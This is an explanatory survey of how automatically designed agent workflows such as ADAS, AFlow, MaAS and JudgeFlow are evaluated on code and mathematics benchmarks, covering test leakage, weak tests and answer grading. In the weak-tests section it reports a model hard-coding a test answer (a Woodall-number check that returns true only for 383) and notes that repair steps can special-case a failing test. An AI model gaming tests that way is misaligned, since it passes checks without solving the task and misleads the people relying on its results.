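# Evaluating automatically designed agent systems: code, mathematics and tool-use benchmarks, transfer tests and fair baselines

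## How agent systems are designed automatically and put to the test

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it answers a question in one pass, without looking anything up, running code or trying again. An agent system is a program that adds these abilities. To answer a query, it calls one or more language models, sometimes along with tools such as web search or a Python interpreter, in a fixed or adaptive order. The underlying language model is called the backbone. People wrote the first agent systems by hand. In a newer approach, automated design, a search program proposes designs, scores them on benchmarks (public sets of questions with known answers) and keeps the best.

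A very small agent system for programming tasks might look like this:

```python
def solve(problem):
    program = ask_model("Write a Python function for: " + problem)
    error = run_tests(program)
    if error:
        program = ask_model("Repair this function: " + program + error)
    return program
```

The backbone is whatever model answers `ask_model`, and the rest is ordinary Python. The program counts as a workflow because the code sets the steps and their order. Without testing and repair, it would be a plain call, a single request to the backbone, which papers label "IO" or "vanilla".

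The code above stays the same, but the steps that run depend on the problem. The backbone answers an easy problem once, because the tests pass, and answers a harder one twice. The survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the reusable template from the graph of steps that runs for a given input. Cost, in particular, depends on that graph.

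Several search methods build workflows out of operators instead of single model calls. An operator is a ready-made block for a common piece of workflow, such as "sample five answers and vote" or "run the tests and repair".

### The handcrafted designs

Automated designs compete against a small and fairly stable set of handcrafted ones, whose prompts and structure people wrote.

Chain of thought (CoT) is the simplest. It prompts the backbone to write out its reasoning before answering, in a single call.

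Self-consistency (CoT-SC) samples several chain-of-thought answers to the same question, usually five, and takes the majority answer. When answers are hard to tally, as with programs, one more model call can pick among them.

In self-refinement, the backbone model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it, using a separate call for each step. It repeats the criticism and revision until the critic call finds no fault or the process reaches a set number of rounds. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, set that limit at five rounds, so a single question can take up to eleven calls.

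In a debate, several copies of a model answer the same question, often in different roles, such as physics expert and chemistry expert. Each copy then receives the others' answers and answers again. Debates typically run for two rounds and end with a majority vote.

In ReAct, the backbone model writes a thought, calls a tool (such as a search engine, calculator or database), receives the result and continues this way until it has an answer. ReAct is a common handcrafted baseline for tasks that need tools.

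### Meta Agent Search

Hu and colleagues divide automated design into a space of possible designs, an algorithm that explores the space, and an evaluation function that scores each candidate. Their method, Meta Agent Search, allows any design that can be written in Python. Later papers usually call it ADAS, after the title of the paper that introduced it. An optimizer model proposes new designs, and an executor model runs them on the problems. In 2024 these were GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-3.5, respectively.

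Each design is one Python function that takes the task and returns an answer. A framework of under 100 lines supplies the basics, such as sending a prompt to a model. The search starts from an archive of handcrafted designs with their scores. In every round the optimizer receives the whole archive and an instruction to propose something interestingly new. It describes an idea and then writes the code for it. Two further prompts make it check the proposal for novelty and mistakes. The framework then runs the new agent on the search split, the problems set aside for choosing a design. If the code crashes, the error message goes back to the optimizer, up to five times. The agent then enters the archive with its score, good or bad. A run lasts 25 or 30 rounds.

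Keeping mediocre designs seems to have helped. On ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, a pattern from round 3 (draft several answers, refine them, combine the best) became the base for most later designs. The best agent combined this pattern with ideas about feedback from rounds 5, 11 and 12. It drafts five programs, drops those that fail every worked example, collects comments on the rest from four simulated reviewers, revises each program three times and merges the top three. In the published code, this can take 41 model calls per puzzle. The agent solved 13.7% of the 60 test puzzles, against 8.0% for self-consistency, the best handcrafted design on ARC. The 95% intervals overlap, so the ARC result alone is weak evidence. The gap was wider on MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems in several languages with 800 test questions, at 53.4% against 39.0% for debate.

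### AFlow

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) also represents workflows as code but narrows the search space. It fixes the model, its temperature (which controls randomness) and the output format, and lets the optimizer change only the prompts and the code that connects the steps. The optimizer can draw on a set of operators, including voting, reviewing and revising, testing, and writing and running a program.

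AFlow searches with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, which use it to choose which lines of play to examine further. Each node in the tree is a complete workflow, and its children are workflows one edit away. The tree starts from a blank workflow, a single model call with no prompt of its own. AFlow runs this workflow five times on the search split and keeps only the problems whose scores vary most between runs, which removes those the backbone model always or never solves.

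Up to 20 rounds follow. Each begins with the choice of a parent from the three best workflows so far and the blank one. If workflow *i* has score *s<sub>i</sub>* and there are *n* candidates, its chance of selection is

$$P(i) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{e^{\alpha(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha(s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

The first term gives every candidate an equal share and the second favours high scores. The blank workflow always stays in the draw, so the search can start afresh in any round. (The paper's main text sets λ to 0.2 and α to 0.4; its appendix has the two values the other way round, which anyone re-running the method should know.)

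The optimizer then receives the parent's code, a record of earlier edits to it and their effect on the score, and logs of wrong and right answers. It makes one modification. The executor runs the new workflow five times on the search problems, and AFlow stores the mean score and whether the edit helped. The search stops early if the top three workflows do not change for five rounds.

In the main experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed workflows and GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model that OpenAI released in July 2024, executed them. This division saves money because a search needs at most 20 proposals but thousands of runs by the executor. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rounds 2 and 3 each added an operator, and rounds 8 and 10 improved a prompt. Round 5 added a review step that overwrote good answers and lowered accuracy. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, the best workflow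 appeared in round 14 and closely resembles the program above. The executor writes three functions, a vote picks one, and the workflow tests it and repairs it if the test fails.

### MaAS

Both methods produce a single design and use it for easy and hard questions alike. *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (MaAS; Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a controller that samples a different system for each query.

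The controller is a small neural network that samples systems of up to four layers. At each layer, it scores the available operators (chain of thought, self-consistency, self-refinement, debate, ReAct and a few more) from a numerical encoding of the query and the operators already chosen. It then selects operators from the highest score down until their scores total more than 0.3. If the two best score 0.2 and 0.15, for example, both run. One option is an early exit, which ends the sampling, so an easy query may get little more than a plain call. In two easy examples from the paper, the early exit had probabilities of 0.37 and 0.47 at the second layer.

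Training uses the search split. For each query, the method samples four systems, runs them and compares the results. The update raises the probability of systems that answered correctly and lowers it for systems that used many tokens, with a small coefficient setting the size of the token penalty. Prompts have no mathematical gradient, so a language model analyses each outcome and writes changes to an operator's prompt, temperature or internal structure. The result is a trained controller and a set of revised operators. Yue and colleagues therefore class ADAS and AFlow as static methods and MaAS as a dynamic one. This flexibility requires training data for each new data distribution, as *HierFlow* (2026), a paper on a competing method, points out.

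All three methods now serve mostly as baselines. Newer searches often edit an agent's whole harness, the code that presents information to the model, exposes actions to it and processes the results. *SoL-Pi* (2026) traces the development from ADAS and AFlow to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own agent code, and to Hyperagents, whose improvement procedure can also be edited. *ADIAS* (2026) compares several such systems and uses a ReAct-style agent as the handcrafted baseline.

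### The usual protocol

Nearly all the published comparisons follow the same routine. Researchers randomly divide a benchmark into a search split and a test split about four times as large. AFlow calls the search split "validation" and MaAS calls it "training". MaAS used 33 search problems and 131 test problems from HumanEval (short Python functions), 86 and 341 from MBPP, 264 and 1,055 from GSM8K, and 119 and 486 from a hard selection of MATH (competition problems). The search uses only the smaller split. When it ends, the researchers freeze the design with the best search score, run it on the test split and report the average of several runs (three for AFlow). Because the search splits are so small, a design can get the best search score by luck.

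The score depends on the task. For programming it is pass@1, the share of problems for which the system's single submitted program passes all the tests. For mathematics it is the share of correct final answers. For reading comprehension it is F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer.

The routine is still in use, although the models it was developed with are now old. *FlowMAS* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), from September, still uses AFlow's one-to-four split, now with five runs and standard deviations, and still compares against ADAS, AFlow and MaAS. One of its three backbones is GPT-4o-mini, which *FlowBank* (2026), from June, uses for every method. The details vary. Hu and colleagues drew 128 search and 800 test questions from most of their benchmarks, and *MetaAgent-X* (2026) runs each ADAS candidate four times during the search so that ADAS gets the same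 budget as the MetaAgent-X method.

### A typical result

AFlow's main table is a good example of the claims this protocol produces. All numbers below are test-split scores from 2024, with GPT-4o-mini as the backbone. HotpotQA and DROP are reading-comprehension sets. MedPrompt, a design from medical question answering, combines three answers through five votes. In MultiPersona, one model plays several characters who confer.

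| Design | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH | HotpotQA | DROP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain call | 87.0 | 71.8 | 92.7 | 48.6 | 68.1 | 68.3 | 72.8 |
| Chain of thought | 88.6 | 71.8 | 92.4 | 48.8 | 67.9 | 78.5 | 74.7 |
| Self-consistency (5 samples) | 91.6 | 73.6 | 92.7 | 50.4 | 68.9 | 78.8 | 76.0 |
| MedPrompt | 91.6 | 73.6 | 90.0 | 50.0 | 68.3 | 78.0 | 75.3 |
| MultiPersona | 89.3 | 73.6 | 92.8 | 50.8 | 69.2 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
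| Self-refinement | 87.8 | 69.8 | 89.6 | 46.1 | 60.8 | 70.2 | 70.7 |
| ADAS | 82.4 | 53.4 | 90.8 | 35.4 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 67.2 |
| AFlow | 94.7 | 83.4 | 93.5 | 56.2 | 73.5 | 80.6 | 80.3 |

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues report that AFlow scores on average 5.7% higher than handcrafted designs and 19.5% higher than earlier automated work. These are relative gains. In points, AFlow leads self-consistency by 4.3 and ADAS by 13.1. Its lead over self-consistency ranges from 0.8 points on GSM8K to 9.8 on MBPP. On HumanEval the lead is 3.1 points, or about four problems out of 131.

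The average of 80.3 is hard to interpret because it mixes three kinds of score, and more than a third of the gain over self-consistency comes from MBPP alone. AFlow's workflow for MBPP can run one of each problem's test cases before it submits, whereas none of the handcrafted designs in the table executes code. Part of the 9.8-point gain on MBPP may therefore come from access to an interpreter and a test case rather than from how the search arranged the steps.

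The AFlow scores in the table do not show whether the gain transfers, because each belongs to a native design, one that the search found on the same dataset and with the same backbone as the test. A transferred design is applied unchanged to another dataset or model, as it would be in most practical uses. In one such case in the paper, a HumanEval workflow that AFlow had found with DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 90.8 when GPT-4o-mini ran it, a little below self-consistency.

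The comparison also favors AFlow, which had a stronger model to propose designs and a search to tune them, while self-consistency had five samples and no tuning. The table has no budget-matched baseline, meaning a simple method given the same money, tokens or model calls. The results for ADAS, the automated rival, also raise doubts. It scores below a plain model call here, although the original ADAS paper reported wins over every handcrafted baseline on GPT-3.5. It gets 53.4 on MBPP, but Zhang, Niu and colleagues measured 68.1 with the same backbone.

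*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) compared six automated systems, including ADAS, AFlow and MaAS, with five-sample self-consistency on harder benchmarks than AFlow's. The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini-2.5-Pro. Self-consistency mostly matched or beat the automated systems, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The automated systems did substantially better only on the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, and only with GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro.

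## Code generation: what HumanEval and MBPP measure

AFlow's biggest gain came on MBPP, where its workflow could run a test case before submitting a program. The significance of that gain depends on what information systems receive in HumanEval and MBPP and how the benchmarks grade their programs.

### The problems

OpenAI built HumanEval in 2021 to measure Codex, a language model it had trained on public code from GitHub. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote the 164 problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published exercises. Each prompt gives a Python function's name and arguments, then a docstring that describes what the function should do, usually with a few worked examples. The model writes the rest, and the finished function must pass every unit test for that problem. The prompt does not show these tests,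 which average 7.7 per problem. Difficulty varies a lot, and a Codex model with 12 billion parameters got 90% of its attempts right on a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, but only 0.5% on one that unscrambles a string.

MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) came from Google in the same year. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge to write a short problem statement, a function that solves it and three tests. This produced 974 problems, most with a one-sentence description and a solution of about five lines. In a sample of 100, 58 were mathematical and 43 involved lists. The prompt contains the description and all three tests, written as `assert` statements. The same three tests determine whether a solution passes, so the original MBPP has no hidden tests.

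MBPP scores also come from different sets of problems. Austin and colleagues found many of the crowdworker-written problems vague or oddly specified, and produced a cleaned subset of 426. On 100 problems that exist in both versions, their largest model solved 63 with the original text and 79 with the cleaned text. MaAS divides 427 problems between search and test, one more than the cleaned subset contains, so the MBPP scores in the workflow papers very probably refer to that easier version. *DolphCoder* (2024) uses 500 problems, and *PaT* (2026) uses a sample of 175.

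### How pass@1 works

Chen and colleagues defined pass@k as the chance that at least one of *k* programs passes all the tests. To estimate it, they drew *n* programs per problem (200 in their case), counted the *c* programs that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* programs picked at random from the *n* all fail. For *k* = 1, the expression reduces to *c*/*n*. If 34 of 200 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.17 and pass@10 is about 0.85.

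An agent system may write many drafts, but pass@1 counts only the program it submits. Comparing the system with a plain model call is therefore fair as long as the system has no access to the benchmark's test results before it submits.

### One problem, solved twice

The following problem is a reworded version of one from HumanEval, which the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved in 17% of its attempts.

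```python
def odd_at_even(numbers):
    """Add up the odd numbers found at even positions.

    odd_at_even([5, 8, 7, 1])     gives 12
    odd_at_even([3, 3, 3, 3, 3])  gives 9
    """
```

Python counts positions from 0, so in the first example the even positions hold 5 and 7. Suppose the backbone counts from 1 instead:

```python
    return sum(x for i, x in enumerate(numbers, start=1)
               if i % 2 == 0 and x % 2 == 1)
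```

With a plain call, this program goes straight to the grader and fails. A test-and-repair workflow first runs the two docstring examples. The program returns 1 for the first list instead of the 12 given in the docstring, so the workflow sends the program and this mismatch back to the backbone. Given the wrong result, the backbone has a good chance of correcting the count to start at 0. If it does, both examples pass on the next run and the workflow submits the corrected function.

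The workflow gave the backbone a second attempt and the result of running the program, which the backbone could not easily work out by reading the code. It did not need to add any knowledge of Python. Austin and colleagues found in 2021 that even their largest model, with 137 billion parameters, generally could not predict a program's output on a given input. Models have improved greatly since, but the difficulty of predicting what code does without running it is the best explanation for the pattern in the workflow scores.

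### JudgeFlow's workflow for MBPP

*JUDGEFLOW* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) searches for workflows built from three kinds of block: a sequence of operators, a loop and an if-else branch. When a workflow fails on a problem, a judge model examines each block's input and output and ranks the blocks by how much each contributed to the failure. The search adds up these ranks over all failures, and an optimizer model then rewrites or removes the block ranked most responsible overall, or adds a new one next to it. The search runs for 20 rounds and allows at most three blocks. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini served as optimizer, judge and executor.

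The best workflow for MBPP has these steps:

1. The executor writes a candidate function.
2. A loop applies the test operator until a stopping condition holds. The operator runs the function on test cases and returns feedback for refinement.
3. A branch runs the test operator once more. If the function still fails, a self-refinement operator revises it, and the workflow submits the revision untested.

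This workflow, which has no debate, roles or voting, scored 83.8 on MBPP, against 73.9 for a plain call. In the same table, chain of thought scored 74.2, self-consistency 73.3 and self-refinement 71.8. Self-refinement also gives the model further attempts, but with only its own criticism to go on, and it scored about two points below the plain call. DyLAN, a handcrafted team of agents, reached 77.3, so running code may not account for the whole ten-point gain, though it seems to account for most of it.

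The gains are smaller on HumanEval, where plain calls already do well. The next table shows scores from four papers, all with GPT-4o-mini as the backbone. Each cell gives HumanEval first and MBPP second. The newest system in the table is OneFlow, from *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues, 2026). It searches much as AFlow does, but a second model reviews each proposal to keep the workflow cheap.

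| Source | Plain call | AFlow | The source's own design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024 | 87.0 / 71.8 | 94.7 / 83.4 | AFlow itself |
| Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025 | 87.1 / 71.8 | 90.9 / 81.7 | MaAS: 92.9 / 82.2 |
| Xu and colleagues, January 2026 | 89.1 / 72.6 | 90.1 / 78.8 | OneFlow: 91.6 / 81.1 |
| Ma and colleagues, February 2026 | 87.0 / 73.9 | 90.1 / 81.7 | JudgeFlow: 93.4 / 83.8 |

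On both benchmarks, AFlow's lowest re-test score is 4.6 points below the score in its own paper. Different optimizers may explain some of the gap. Zhang, Niu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to propose AFlow's workflows, but Xu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger optimizer than the original, and still measured the lowest MBPP score. Their AFlow score on HumanEval is no higher than the 90.3 they measured for chain of thought. On MBPP, AFlow scores 6 to 12 points above a plain call in all four papers, so that advantage is robust. A one-point lead on HumanEval is well within sampling error.

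### Which tests the workflow runs

A test operator can give a workflow information about whether a program will pass grading before the workflow submits it. How much information it gives depends on where its tests come from. In the extreme case, the operator runs the grading tests themselves and the workflow stops at the first program that passes. The score reported as pass@1 is then actually pass@k, where *k* is the number of attempts.

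Chen and colleagues' best Codex model solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one program per problem. When they generated 100 programs per problem and submitted the one the model gave the highest average probability, the score rose to 44.5%. When they used the grading tests to choose the program, the score was 77.5%. Weaker models gain more from extra attempts than strong ones do, so these differences would be much smaller for a 2026 backbone, but in the same direction.

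According to AFlow's appendix, its test operator runs the benchmark's public tests on HumanEval, presumably the docstring examples. MBPP has no public tests, so AFlow follows an earlier paper on debugging and uses the first test case of each problem, which is also one of the tests that grade the program. If the program fails, the operator shows the failure to the backbone model and asks for a repair, up to three times. AFlow's best MBPP workflow then adds one last repair. Including the three initial drafts and the vote, the workflow can make up to eight model calls for a short function, and a grading test guides most of the repairs. AFlow's HumanEval score therefore measures what a system can do with the information in the prompt and an interpreter, while its MBPP score also reflects advance knowledge of one grading result.

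The search also found an MBPP workflow in which the model writes three to five extra tests. The code in the appendix suggests that these tests never run, because the function that executes the program receives only the program and its name. The tests may still be included in the repair prompt.

The standard MBPP prompt shows every method the same three tests, but AFlow can also run them, which a plain call cannot. Austin and colleagues found that showing tests as text helped very little, since their model solved only three more problems with three asserts in the prompt than with one. If reading the tests helps so little and running them is worth around ten points, then the leak lies in running them, and showing them to the plain call does not make the comparison fair. *PaT* criticises MBPP more generally because its prompts contain the grading tests and so favour methods that select or refine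 programs.

In MaAS, by contrast, the testing operator has a model write test cases for the generated code, following the test designer in a system called AgentCoder, according to the appendix by Zhang, Niu and colleagues. If so, its MBPP score of 82.2 does not depend on the benchmark's own tests, unless the model copies them from the prompt. The re-run of AFlow in the same paper scored about the same, 81.7, which is useful evidence about the size of the leak, since a system can apparently get most of the MBPP gain from tests it writes for itself. However, a wrong test written by the model can send a correct program back for repair. MaAS may also select its ReAct operator, which has a code interpreter, so the testing operator is probably not the only source of its gain.

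JudgeFlow's score is the hardest to interpret because the paper describes an operator that runs solutions "against test cases" without specifying which ones. JudgeFlow takes its operator set from AFlow, MaAS and MermaidFlow, and the first two differ on which tests they use. If JudgeFlow follows AFlow, its 83.8 on MBPP was obtained with access to a grading test before submission, and its loop uses that test heavily by repeating the test operator until a condition holds. If it follows MaAS, the 83.8 is a cleaner result than AFlow's. JudgeFlow leads MaAS by 1.6 points in the same table, a gap small enough for the choice of tests to explain. The workflow also scored 93.9 on HumanEval without any changes, so it at least does not depend on MBPP's particular tests.

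### Weak tests

Even when no tests have leaked, wrong programs will pass if there are too few tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect on HumanEval with a tool called EvalPlus. For each problem, ChatGPT reads the reference solution and writes about 30 inputs that might expose errors. An ordinary program then mutates these, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce another 1,000. Some problems do not define what should happen on every input, so the researchers added conditions to 83 of the 164 problems to filter out invalid inputs. A candidate program passes if its output matches the reference solution's on every remaining input.

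The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has 764 tests per problem on average, 80 times as many as HumanEval. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4 to 76.2, and ChatGPT's from 73.2 to 63.4. One of ChatGPT's wrong programs was meant to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted them but then converted the result to a set, which does not keep the order, and it still passed the original tests.

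Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, trailed ChatGPT by 1.9 points on HumanEval but led it by 3.7 on HumanEval+, so weak tests can change which model ranks higher as well as inflate scores. The workflow papers often rank their designs on gaps of that size. HumanEval+ also replaces 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions that were defective. Ten had faulty logic, including a date checker that rejected 31 December 1999; five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list; and three were too slow.

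Austin and colleagues had already found the same weakness in MBPP. One problem asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. None of its tests uses a string with more than two occurrences, and all the programs their best model wrote deleted every occurrence. When they wrote harder tests for 50 problems, the number solved fell from 33 to 29, which suggests that about 12% of the apparent successes were wrong. In rare cases the model hard-coded the test answers. Asked to detect Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, ...), it wrote a function that returns true only for 383, the one positive example in the prompt. MBPP+, the stricter version from the EvalPlus project, has 35 times as many tests as MBPP, according to *DolphCoder*.

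Weak tests are a particular problem for workflows that test and repair. Such a workflow stops once its visible tests pass, so any remaining errors are ones those tests cannot detect. If the grader's tests are few and similar to the visible ones, many of the faulty programs will be counted as correct. A repair step that sees the failing test can also pass it by special-casing it, as in the Woodall example. The AFlow, MaAS and JudgeFlow papers report scores only on the original benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of their ten-point gain on MBPP would remain on MBPP+. Some newer work on agent workflows has switched; *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (June 2026) uses both HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The extra tests add little expense because they need no model calls. Liu and colleagues also offer a reduced set of about 16 tests per problem that is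 nearly as strict, on which GPT-4 scores 78.0.

### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its problems or solutions were in the model's training data. To guard against this in 2021, Chen and colleagues wrote new problems for HumanEval, and Austin and colleagues searched their training data for the lines of MBPP's reference solutions. Only 32 of the 974 problems had more than half of their solution's lines in any one document. But those checks covered the models of 2021, and both benchmarks have been on the public web ever since. Checking one model's training data doesn't show whether the next model's is contaminated. Developers can remove overlapping text before training, as the *DolphCoder* team did by matching short runs of words, though that filter would miss a paraphrased solution.

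Contamination distorts comparisons between designs less than comparisons between models, because every design calls the same backbone model. It mainly shrinks the differences between designs. If the backbone has memorised a solution, a plain call already succeeds and no workflow can improve on it.

### Where code evaluation stands in late 2026

HumanEval was already close to saturated in 2024. In AFlow's tests that year, a plain call to GPT-4o scored 93.9, which leaves about eight of the 131 test problems unsolved, and the best AFlow workflow reduced that to five. In January 2026, Xu and colleagues measured 83.5 for chain of thought with Qwen-3 8B, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics card. MBPP nominally has more room for improvement, but the designs in the table above have stayed between 79 and 84 since 2024, and a stronger optimizer, GPT-4o, raised JudgeFlow only to 84.5.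 Both benchmarks remain useful for small or partly trained models, and *daVinci-LLM* (March 2026), a study of pretraining, still uses them.

The field's next standard was SWE-bench, which gives a system a real issue from a GitHub project, along with the project's code, and tests the system's change. OpenAI gave up on the curated version, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026. Epoch AI's September page on the benchmark gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems in training, which is the contamination problem again, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. HumanEval's tests had the opposite weakness, accepting wrong programs.

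LiveCodeBench deals with contamination by collecting programming-contest problems with their publication dates, so researchers can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, instead grades a change by whether a project's maintainer would merge it. The best score in Anthropic's November comparison was 49.1%, by Claude Fable 5.2, so this benchmark is far from saturated.

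Some automated design work has also moved to repository tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that rewrites its own code, was already scoring its agents on SWE-bench tasks in 2025. The workflow searches in the table above still use short functions, where running and repairing code in a loop is enough to beat the baselines. Ordinary handcrafted agents already do this on repository tasks, so a search there has to improve on them in other ways.

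## Mathematical reasoning: what GSM8K, SVAMP and MATH measure

In mathematics benchmarks, the grader looks for the final answer in the system's reply and compares it with an answer key, and the workflow has no tests to run. How much a better design can raise the score depends on the rule for extracting the answer and on the problems, which are primary-school sums in some benchmarks and competition problems in others.

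### The four datasets

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that people wrote from scratch. A problem in its style:

> A bakery bakes 6 trays of 12 rolls. It sells 50 rolls at 2 dollars each and the rest at half price. How much money does it take in?

GSM8K problems take two to eight steps to solve and require nothing beyond early algebra. In one, a bakery with 72 rolls takes in 100 dollars for the first 50 and 22 dollars for the remaining 22, for a total of 122 dollars. In 2021, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters, trained on the set, solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it gave only the answer. From the trend across model sizes, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model trained this way would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to reach 80%. By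 2024, a plain call to GPT-4o-mini scored at least 87%.

Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) created SVAMP because they doubted older sets of this kind. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, they deleted the question from each test problem, leaving only the story. The best model still got 64.4% right on one older set and 77.7% on another, so it was largely guessing the calculation from the story's wording. In one case, a deliberately simple model paid attention only to the word "every" and multiplied, even when the question called for division. For SVAMP, they rewrote 100 seed problems into 1,000, none of which needs more than two operations. The table shows the main kinds of change, applied to a problem in the same style.

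| Version | Text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Nina had 9 stamps and Omar had 4. Nina gave Omar 2. How many does Nina have now? | 7 |
| New question | (same story) How many does Omar have now? | 6 |
| New reasoning | Nina had 9 stamps and Omar had 4. Omar gave Nina 2. How many does Nina have now? | 11 |
| New order only | Nina gave Omar 2 stamps. If she had 9 and he had 4 at first, how many does Nina have now? | 7 |

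The best model of 2021 scored 43.8% on SVAMP, against 82.2% on the set that supplied the seeds.

MultiArith, an older dataset by Roy and Roth, has short problems that need more than one operation, such as "A shop has 4 boxes of 9 pens and sells 11 pens. How many are left?"

MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) presents 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) gives the split as 7,500 training and 5,000 test problems and lists the American contests AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME among the sources. An easy problem, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) prints as its example, asks for the number of ways to choose *n* things from *n*, which is 1. A problem in the style of the upper levels might ask how many ordered pairs of positive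 integers (*a*, *b*) satisfy 1/*a* + 1/*b* = 1/12. To solve it, one can rewrite the equation as (*a* − 12)(*b* − 12) = 144 and count the 15 divisors of 144.

### How a grader reads the answer

A model's reply is usually several paragraphs long, so the grader needs a rule for finding the answer in it. A common rule for GSM8K is to take the last number in the reply. The usual rule for MATH is to take whatever the model put inside `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that draws a frame. The next table applies both rules to three replies to the bakery problem, all with the same correct working.

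| How the reply ends | Last number | Contents of the box |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery takes in 122 dollars from its 72 rolls. | 72, wrong | nothing found, wrong |
| The bakery takes in `\boxed{122}` dollars. | 122, right | 122, right |
| Total: `\boxed{122 dollars}` | 122, right | wrong, unless the grader strips units |

MATH answers are harder to grade because they include fractions, roots and algebraic expressions. The official grader puts each answer in a standard form and then requires an exact match. If it does not convert decimals to fractions, it rejects 0.25 when the answer key has 1/4. *MathChat* (2023), which has GPT-4 work through problems in conversation with a program that runs its Python code, avoided this problem by checking every answer by hand. Checking by hand is impractical in a search that runs a workflow thousands of times.

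In AFlow's published search log for MATH, the answer format probably affected one score. Round 1, the blank workflow, scored 48.7 on the search problems. Round 8 sampled several solutions and picked one, which would normally help a little, but it scored 43.4. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues offer two explanations in their appendix. One is that round 8 dropped Python execution, but this can't explain the drop from round 1, because the search first added Python execution in round 2. The other is that round 8's prompt asked for a "clear, concise final answer" without asking for a box. If that is the cause, the prompt's wording lowered the score by about five points, which is as much as many designs gain.

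Format also affected later rounds. In round 13 the optimizer told the executor to separate multiple answers with commas. The workflow then gave 55 answers with commas and scored 51.9, compared with 43 such answers and a score of 55.1 in round 5. The optimizer never received the grading rule, but it inferred the boxed format from logs of right and wrong answers. Some of what a search finds on MATH is therefore the answer format the grader accepts, and a researcher could put the same instruction in the plain call's prompt.

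The next table compares three papers' results for the same methods. All three papers use GPT-4o-mini as the backbone and test splits of nearly the same size.

| Source | GSM8K: plain call | GSM8K: self-consistency | GSM8K: AFlow | MATH subset: plain call | MATH subset: self-consistency | MATH subset: AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 93.5 | 48.6 | 50.4 | 56.2 |
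| Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025 | 87.5 | 87.6 | 91.2 | 46.3 | 47.9 | 51.3 |
| Xu and colleagues, January 2026 | 87.0 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 51.3 | 37.7 | 55.6 |

On GSM8K, the plain call's score varies more between papers than AFlow's, which is fairly stable. AFlow's lead over the plain call is 0.8 points in its own paper, 3.7 in the MaAS paper and 6.6 in Xu and colleagues' tests. The most likely causes of the low baselines are the prompt and the rule for extracting answers. Temperature doesn't explain them, since Xu and colleagues set it to 0, as AFlow's team did for GPT-4o-mini.

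Xu and colleagues' self-consistency score on MATH, 37.7, is stranger. Voting raised their GSM8K score by more than five points but lowered their MATH score by 13.6. Voting over five samples from a model that is right half the time should not do that much worse than taking one sample. The voting step probably lost the box around the final answer, or counted equal answers in different notation as different votes. Using 37.7 as the baseline would greatly overrate every workflow in the table.

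### One name, several tests

The AFlow and MaAS papers both report testing on 617 MATH problems at level 5, the hardest, from four subjects: counting and probability, number theory, prealgebra and precalculus. MaAS gives the level only in its appendix. Both papers cite *Data Interpreter* (2024), a paper on a data science agent, which in turn follows *MathChat*.

The number 617 is probably a mistake. *MathChat* lists 123, 154, 193 and 135 level-5 test problems in these subjects, a total of 605. MaAS's search and test splits have 119 and 486 problems, which also add up to 605. AFlow's search scores are fractions of 119 (48.7% is 58 out of 119), so AFlow very likely used the same 605 problems.

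The choice of subjects matters more. *MathChat* has results by subject for GPT-4 in 2023, with and without Python. Adding these up separately for the four chosen subjects and for the two algebra subjects that the workflow papers leave out gives the following:

| Level-5 problems | Number | Plain GPT-4 | GPT-4 writes one program | MathChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four subjects AFlow and MaAS use | 605 | 31.6 | 44.5 | 49.4 |
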